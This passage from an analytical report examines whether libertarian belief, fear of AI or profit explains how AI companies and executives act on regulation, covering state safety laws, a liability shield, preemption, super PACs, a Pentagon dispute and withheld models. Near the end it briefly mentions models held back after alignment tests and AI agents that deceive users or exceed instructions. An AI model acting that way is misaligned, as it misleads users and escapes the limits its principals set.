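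*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a divide even within Anthropic, between effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the company's stock market listing. It also reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Employees of Meta, which was not founded out of fear of AI, might have different views again.

### The "techno-supremacy doctrine"

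The most systematic evidence about executives comes from *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), which examined what they publish for signs of "excessive, often uncritical trust" in technology's power to solve complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina based his description of the doctrine on the work of four critics, including Morozov. Its believers see social issues as technical ones, look for a single solution, rank technology above other remedies and have an almost religious faith in it.

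Pérez-Urbina first listed 19 powerful people, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, the leaders of the largest AI companies, and partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He found 32 suitable articles, posts and book chapters, and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most about the subject: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Marc Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

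He then scored individual sentences, counting one or two points for the doctrine if a sentence supports it and one or two points against if it contradicts it. The final score is the difference between the two totals per thousand words.

The typical text moderately favoured the doctrine, but the authors differed widely. Andreessen's two essays were among the most one-sided in its favour, and a 2023 speech by Amodei was the most strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts promised a near-utopia and also presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13 of the 14, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical remedy. Andreessen's manifesto, the exception, acknowledged no risks.

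The scoring rules can produce odd results, such as opposite scores for two articles that propose the same remedies. Suppose an executive writes a 1,000-word article that mentions critics' fear that AI will spread lies, says her company is building software to detect them, and asks Congress to make companies liable. The critics' fear counts one point for the doctrine, the software counts two points for it, and the proposed law counts two points against it, so her score is +1. If she had presented the fear as her own, it would have counted one point against the doctrine, and her score would have been −1.

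The points also measure how texts are worded, not whether the trust they express is excessive. "This vaccine will end the epidemic" would score the same whether or not it was true. Pérez-Urbina apparently coded the texts alone, so unlike Nachtwey and Seidl, he could not report how often coders agreed. He calls his scores heuristics and uses them mainly to choose passages for closer reading.

His evidence of change over time is weaker. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, but he compares only two texts per person and warns that authors adapt to their audience. He also suggests that 18 of the 19 executives showed their distance from the prevailing concern about safety by not signing the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. Yet Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who did not sign the letter, signed a statement two months later that preventing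 extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have objected to a pause, but they publicly acknowledged the danger.

### What do Altman and Amodei actually propose?

Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024) deserves its high score. He writes that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", and lists fixing the climate and establishing a space colony among AI's future triumphs. He worries that a shortage of chips and energy could make AI a tool for the rich and a cause of wars, so he proposes producing more chips and energy. This is solutionism in Morozov's sense, because it treats a dispute over who gets a valuable resource as a problem of supply.

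In 2021, however, Altman had published a much more political essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, which is not among the 14 texts. He proposed that the government tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult. He estimated that each might receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. This plan conflicts with the libertarianism of Nozick, who compared taxing earnings to forced labour.

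The 2021 essay is still deterministic in one respect, because Altman took the coming of powerful AI as given and saw the role of politics as sharing out the wealth. He did not suggest that voters might decide whether companies should build it. But a sample that included this essay would have given a different picture of his attitude to redistribution.

Amodei's best-known essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is more selective in its optimism. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He is less confident that it can reduce inequality or make poor countries grow, because economies are complicated and people get in the way. He doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of planning an economy without market prices, which was the basis of Hayek's case against planners. He also sees no strong reason to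 expect AI to favour democracy.

Amodei is thus less confident about problems the more political they are, roughly in line with Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. He also writes that the present economic system may stop making sense, and that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. Pérez-Urbina calls this mixture "benign techno-optimism", though he suspects it may also protect the industry from more radical criticism.

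The essay's section on world politics is weaker. Amodei wants democracies to secure a lead in AI and keep advanced chips from their rivals, and he hopes this advantage will eventually persuade other countries to join them. This plan relies heavily on governments, so it is not libertarian, but he still treats a technical lead as the way to settle a political contest. A rival government may respond by racing harder.

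Amodei has repeatedly asked for regulation. In the 2023 speech that scored lowest in the study, he described Anthropic's safety policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called for laws requiring AI companies to be open about their models' risks, and for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. The goals in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* include solving the technical problems of AI safety, but also having the law "backstop" safe practice and sharing AI's benefits with everyone.

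These essays are public statements by people with companies to promote, and those companies may lobby for weaker measures than the essays support. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Still, the essays are evidence against any claim that leading AI executives share a libertarian creed. Of the seven authors, Andreessen comes closest to holding one, and he runs an investment firm, not an AI company.

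### Is "frontier AI" a settler's phrase?

People in the industry often call the most capable AI models "frontier AI". The phrase spread in 2023, when four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum and the British government made "frontier AI" the focus of its safety summit. Gina Helfrich, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 2024 that people should stop using the phrase, partly because it is associated with colonial conquest.

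The word "frontier" does have a history tied to the settlement of the American West, but it has other histories too. Economists have long used it for the limit of what is possible with existing technology, and scientists speak of the frontiers of knowledge. A simple way to tell the meanings apart is to replace "frontier" with "leading edge" and see whether the sentence loses any meaning.

Wilmers and colleagues call Anthropic "a company at the frontier of AI adoption", using "frontier" to mean the leading edge. The word has the same meaning in the name of Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which tests AI systems to find out the full extent of what they can do. But when Andreessen writes that the technological frontier is "wide open", the word means unsettled territory, since a leading edge cannot be open. Barlow's electronic frontier uses the word in this second sense too.

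Policy writers often use "frontier" for something to be regulated or slowed down, whereas Turner's settlers went to the frontier to get away from the tax-gatherer. In the proposed Frontier Act, which Mowshowitz compares with Anthropic's draft, the word identifies the developers that legislators want to regulate. Amodei's title *We Must Pace the Frontier* also makes sense only if people can slow the frontier down.

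Helfrich could still be right about how the word affects listeners. "Frontier" makes the companies it describes sound like pioneers and suggests that AI can advance in only one direction. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving people two versions of the same policy proposal, one about "frontier" models and one about "the most advanced" models, and comparing how much regulation each group supports.

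## Does belief or commercial interest explain how AI companies act on regulation?

Lobbying, political donations and refused contracts are better evidence of what a company wants than an executive's essay, because they cost the company far more money. If AI companies acted on libertarian beliefs, they would consistently oppose state power, even when it made them richer. If they acted on commercial interest, they would fight expensive rules but welcome contracts, subsidies and any rule that mainly burdened their rivals. Fear of AI is also a belief, and companies acting on it would support rules even if they had to pay for them.

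Broockman and colleagues separated founders' values from their interests by asking about florists, a business unrelated to their own. AI companies do not lobby about unrelated businesses, so the useful cases are those in which a company's commercial interests conflict with its supposed beliefs.

### State laws from 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of models that cost over $100 million to train write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over severe harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill in 2024, and OpenAI said the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic first asked legislators to bar the state from punishing a company before any harm had happened, which is close to Adam Thierer's idea of permissionless innovation. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario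 Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Both libertarian belief and commercial interest could explain opposition to SB 1047, so the opposition doesn't show which one motivated it. AI companies' responses to the later laws are more informative because those laws required less.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, but OpenAI did not. Andreessen Horowitz complained that it regulated how companies develop AI rather than how people use it.

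The fight over New York's RAISE Act was rougher. In June 2025, legislators passed a bill stronger than SB 53, and Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, another start-up investor, were backing a campaign for a veto. Both are partners of the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for small technology companies. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE.

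Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 after changes that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), brought it into line with SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the original bill required audits and that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent firm to audit them every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that neither California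 nor New York requires such audits.

| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz and the lobby it backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Cautiously favourable once amended | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Critical |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025) | Welcomed the amended law | Welcomed the amended law | Sought a veto, then softened |
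| SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Objected to the audits |

OpenAI moved from opposing a state law to endorsing one that goes further than California's or New York's. A libertarian company would not have done this. But the law required little of OpenAI, because auditors will check only whether a developer has followed its own published plan, and both companies had been publishing such plans for years. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told WTTW News that a company could do everything it promised and still release something risky (*Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

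NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent other large companies including Google, Amazon and Meta, opposed SB 315 because nobody had yet certified any auditors or agreed on what they should check. That objection is reasonable for an audit of a model's safety, but weaker for an audit of whether a company kept its commitments, with more than a year to prepare.

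The American Innovators Network is an unusual case because it objects to part of SB 315, which would require nothing of nearly all the founders it speaks for. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said the big AI companies were essentially regulating themselves and found everything in the bill "defensible" except the audits, according to Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*. At a June round table run by Axios (2026) and sponsored by the network, founders voiced similar fears that rules would entrench the largest companies. Audits do weigh more on smaller firms, but the bill's threshold is $500 million in revenue, and a company that size is hardly a start-up.

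Direct cost cannot explain why the start-up lobby fought so hard, but indirect cost might. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open-source AI, objected that RAISE would hold developers liable for uses they cannot control, which could discourage the open releases that start-ups build on. Investors may also hope that some of their companies will grow large enough to lose the exemption. Still, Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI, which accepted the Illinois audits. Andreessen's conviction that small rules lead to larger ones explains his firm's conduct at least as well as its financial interests do.

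### Who pays for a catastrophe?

Illinois legislators were discussing audits at the same time as another bill, SB 3444, and companies' responses to that bill are much better evidence of whether belief or commercial interest explains their actions. SB 3444 would have protected developers of the most powerful models from liability if their AI contributed to a disaster, even one involving biological or nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed the bill in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

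PPC Land reports that the protection would not have covered a developer who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer would have qualified if at least 100 people were injured, but oddly could still have been sued for injuring fewer.

Libertarians should dislike this bill because it blocks the lawsuits that Thierer prefers to rules written in advance. A company that wants neither the rules nor the lawsuits is asking the state to let it impose risks on other people without getting their consent or compensating them. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore strong evidence that commercial interest, rather than libertarian principle, explains its conduct.

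There is a respectable argument for limiting liability. In 1957 Congress capped what nuclear operators would owe after an accident, because no private company would build reactors if one accident could bankrupt it. But a cap alone leaves victims to bear the remaining losses, so Congress also made operators carry insurance, and later contribute to a common fund, to provide victims with some compensation.

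Anthropic's opposition to the shield is harder to explain by profit, since the shield would have protected it too. It did have a commercial motive, because it markets itself as the careful company and opposing the shield was good advertising. But that advertising was probably worth less than immunity from a billion-dollar claim, if Anthropic thinks such claims are at all likely, as its leaders say they do.

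### One law or fifty?

Any company that sells AI nationwide would rather follow one law than fifty. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, urged senators to support a pause (*AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*), while Amodei argued against the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republicans were looking for another bill in which to include the idea, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

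Donald Trump then tried without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows the attempt:

- In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
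- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules.

Colorado's 2024 law regulated the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but the state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Musk had supported SB 1047, so he is apparently willing to let states regulate AI to prevent catastrophes but not discrimination. That could reflect a belief about which danger is real, but SB 1047 would also have bound his larger competitors.

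In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding requirements for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. Her version is now more likely to advance, because Democrats take over the House in January.

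In an article on the Commerce Clause, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes a constitutional case that Congress should govern the national market and states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders. This position is in tension with another libertarian tradition, represented by Patri Friedman, who wanted governments to compete for residents. Fifty states with their own AI laws look like the kind of competition he had in mind.

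The firm can reasonably answer that a developer cannot escape California's law by moving to Texas, because the law covers products offered in California wherever the developer is based. Illinois legislators estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so three legislatures can set terms for people who never voted for them. Tiebout's model of competing towns assumes that no town imposes its rules on its neighbours. A libertarian can therefore support a light federal rule that overrides state laws on principle, but a company that only wants to reduce its legal costs would support it too.

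Anthropic objected to an override that put nothing in place of the state laws. The draft bill that Mowshowitz criticised shows that Anthropic, too, would accept substantial federal override if it liked the federal law.

### The rival political committees

In 2026, both sides took the argument to voters through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

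Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under a single national law. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, double what Bloomberg Government had reported earlier in the year. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Amodei gave it $1 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave an associated nonprofit $40 million, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company had barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections.

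Estimates of the total range from $72 million to $79 million. Gage's lower figure includes $27.9 million from committees that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from committees that want more regulation, so the money in AI politics comes from both sides.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

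Leading the Future did worse in November. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did the network's candidates in close House races in Montana and North Carolina. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. Leading the Future did win in Florida's 25th district, where it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First backed his Republican opponent. Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress.

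Party explains nearly all of these results, so they are weak evidence of voters' views on AI regulation. Gage and Sataua name 13 general-election candidates in notable races across the two networks. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a committee could have built a strong record just by backing Democrats. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who favour regulation, also say in *AISN #85* that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

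Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes the same habit among cryptocurrency committees. The main one won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Spending on a safe seat makes commercial sense because, although it doesn't change who wins, it buys the gratitude of someone who will vote on bills.

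The donations are weak evidence of motive, even though they are large. Andreessen thinks heavy regulation would be a disaster for humanity, and it would also be a disaster for his fund, so he would donate the same amount whether he acted from belief or commercial interest. Anthropic paid to promote rules that would bind it, but the rules would also bind its competitors, so either motive could explain its spending too. Each donor's political network supported candidates from both parties, so neither network was promoting a general philosophy of government.

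OpenAI also shows why it is risky to say what "a company" believes. Its president was one of the largest donors to a network that attacked the RAISE Act, while its lobbyist was telling Illinois senators that their state, California and New York could lead by passing "aligned frameworks". In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Working for the state

Defence contracts are compatible with libertarianism, because even Nozick's minimal state would have to equip an army. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as Army Secretary, as part of a wider move into defence. Libertarian belief, patriotism or commercial interest could explain these moves, so they are weak evidence for any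 one of them.

Refusing a defense contract reveals more about a company's motives than accepting one. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

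Anthropic was risking far more than one contract, because other companies that work for the military might have had to drop it too. Its stand won it admirers and customers, but it could not have counted on that beforehand. Despite this risk, the AI company that asks most often for regulation resisted the state over surveillance, which libertarians have always cared about. Fear of what AI could do in the wrong hands explains both its support for regulation and its resistance to the state, without any need to assume libertarian beliefs.

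Export controls let officials decide what a company may sell and to whom, so a libertarian would need a strong security argument to accept them. Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, has fought them. The limits help Anthropic because it buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia loses customers. Commercial interest therefore predicts both positions, but it explains less well why Anthropic stopped selling its own models to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, a decision that an executive expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

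Anthropic has since faced government restrictions itself. A video published with Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reported that the government had lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards.

### Why would a company ask for rules?

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, a request that libertarian belief does not explain. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Commercial interest could explain the change. OpenAI was well ahead in 2023, when a licence would mostly have obstructed its challengers, but by 2025 it had serious rivals and a licence could have slowed it down. Altman may also have changed his mind about the danger or responded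 to the change of president.

Rivalry can also lead a company to sincerely want the rules it asks for. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend $100 million on testing a model. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them will take $300 million in sales from the rival. If either company skips them, the risk of an accident will cost each company $250 million on average, in lawsuits and lost trust.

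| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | −$100 million | −$650 million |
| Company skips the tests | +$50 million | −$250 million |

Suppose two rival AI companies are each better off skipping safety tests, whatever the other does. Both skip them and lose $250 million each, when they would have lost only $100 million each if both had tested. A law requiring both to test would save each company $150 million and make everybody safer. Executives in this position would sincerely want regulation, and they would ask for it out of self-interest.

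The argument depends on the law covering everyone who matters and on how much the accident costs the companies. If the victims cannot sue, the $250 million shrinks, and the companies have less reason to want the law. In this way too, OpenAI's support for a liability shield worked against its support for safety rules.

Companies sometimes hold back models when no law requires it. Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos was too good at hacking for a public release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

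These decisions show that safety standards can stop a product, which some critics had doubted, but they don't show whether the companies acted from belief or commercial interest. An AI agent that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a car maker would delay a model with faulty brakes for commercial reasons alone. The delays were also short. Anthropic released a model of the same class with safeguards in June, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Giving up a lead for a year would be much better evidence of a company's motives. Libertarians don't object to these decisions, since nobody forced the companies to make them.

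### The race with China

Companies also use rivalry between countries as an argument. The heads of Leading the Future said laws like RAISE would "open the door for China to win", in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Anthropic cites China too, but to argue for export controls. Nvidia replies that China will build its own chips if it cannot buy American ones.

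Each of these companies cites competition with China to support the policy that suits its business. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but fear of China doesn't explain much about their positions. The argument that regulation would help China also applies to some rules much better than others. Strict liability or a ban on releasing open models might slow American developers down, but having to publish a safety plan and pay an auditor to review it seems unlikely to let China overtake them.

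### Which cases tell the explanations apart?

| Conduct | Libertarian belief? | Fear of AI? | Profit or rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The start-up lobby fights laws that exempt start-ups | Yes | No | Only indirectly |
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorse SB 315 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI supports the liability shield | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic opposes the liability shield | Yes | Yes | Only through its reputation |
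| Anthropic rejects the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Yes | Only through its reputation |
| Anthropic supports limits on chip sales | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developers withhold models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the delay is short |

"Yes" in the table means only that the motive could have produced the conduct. Comparing the entries in each row shows that most of these episodes prove little about motive. The decisions to withhold models are consistent with every motive listed. Opposition to SB 1047 fits a profit motive as well as a libertarian one, though it is the episode critics cite most often as proof of Silicon Valley's libertarianism.

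Commercial interest can account for all of OpenAI's actions in the table, while libertarian belief fails to explain two of them. Anthropic's conduct fits fear of AI in every row, including those where it stood to lose money, although the rules it favours rarely hurt it more than its rivals. Andreessen Horowitz comes closest to opposing regulation on principle, but its opposition is selective, since it also lobbies Washington to spend more of the defence budget on companies like those it has invested in.
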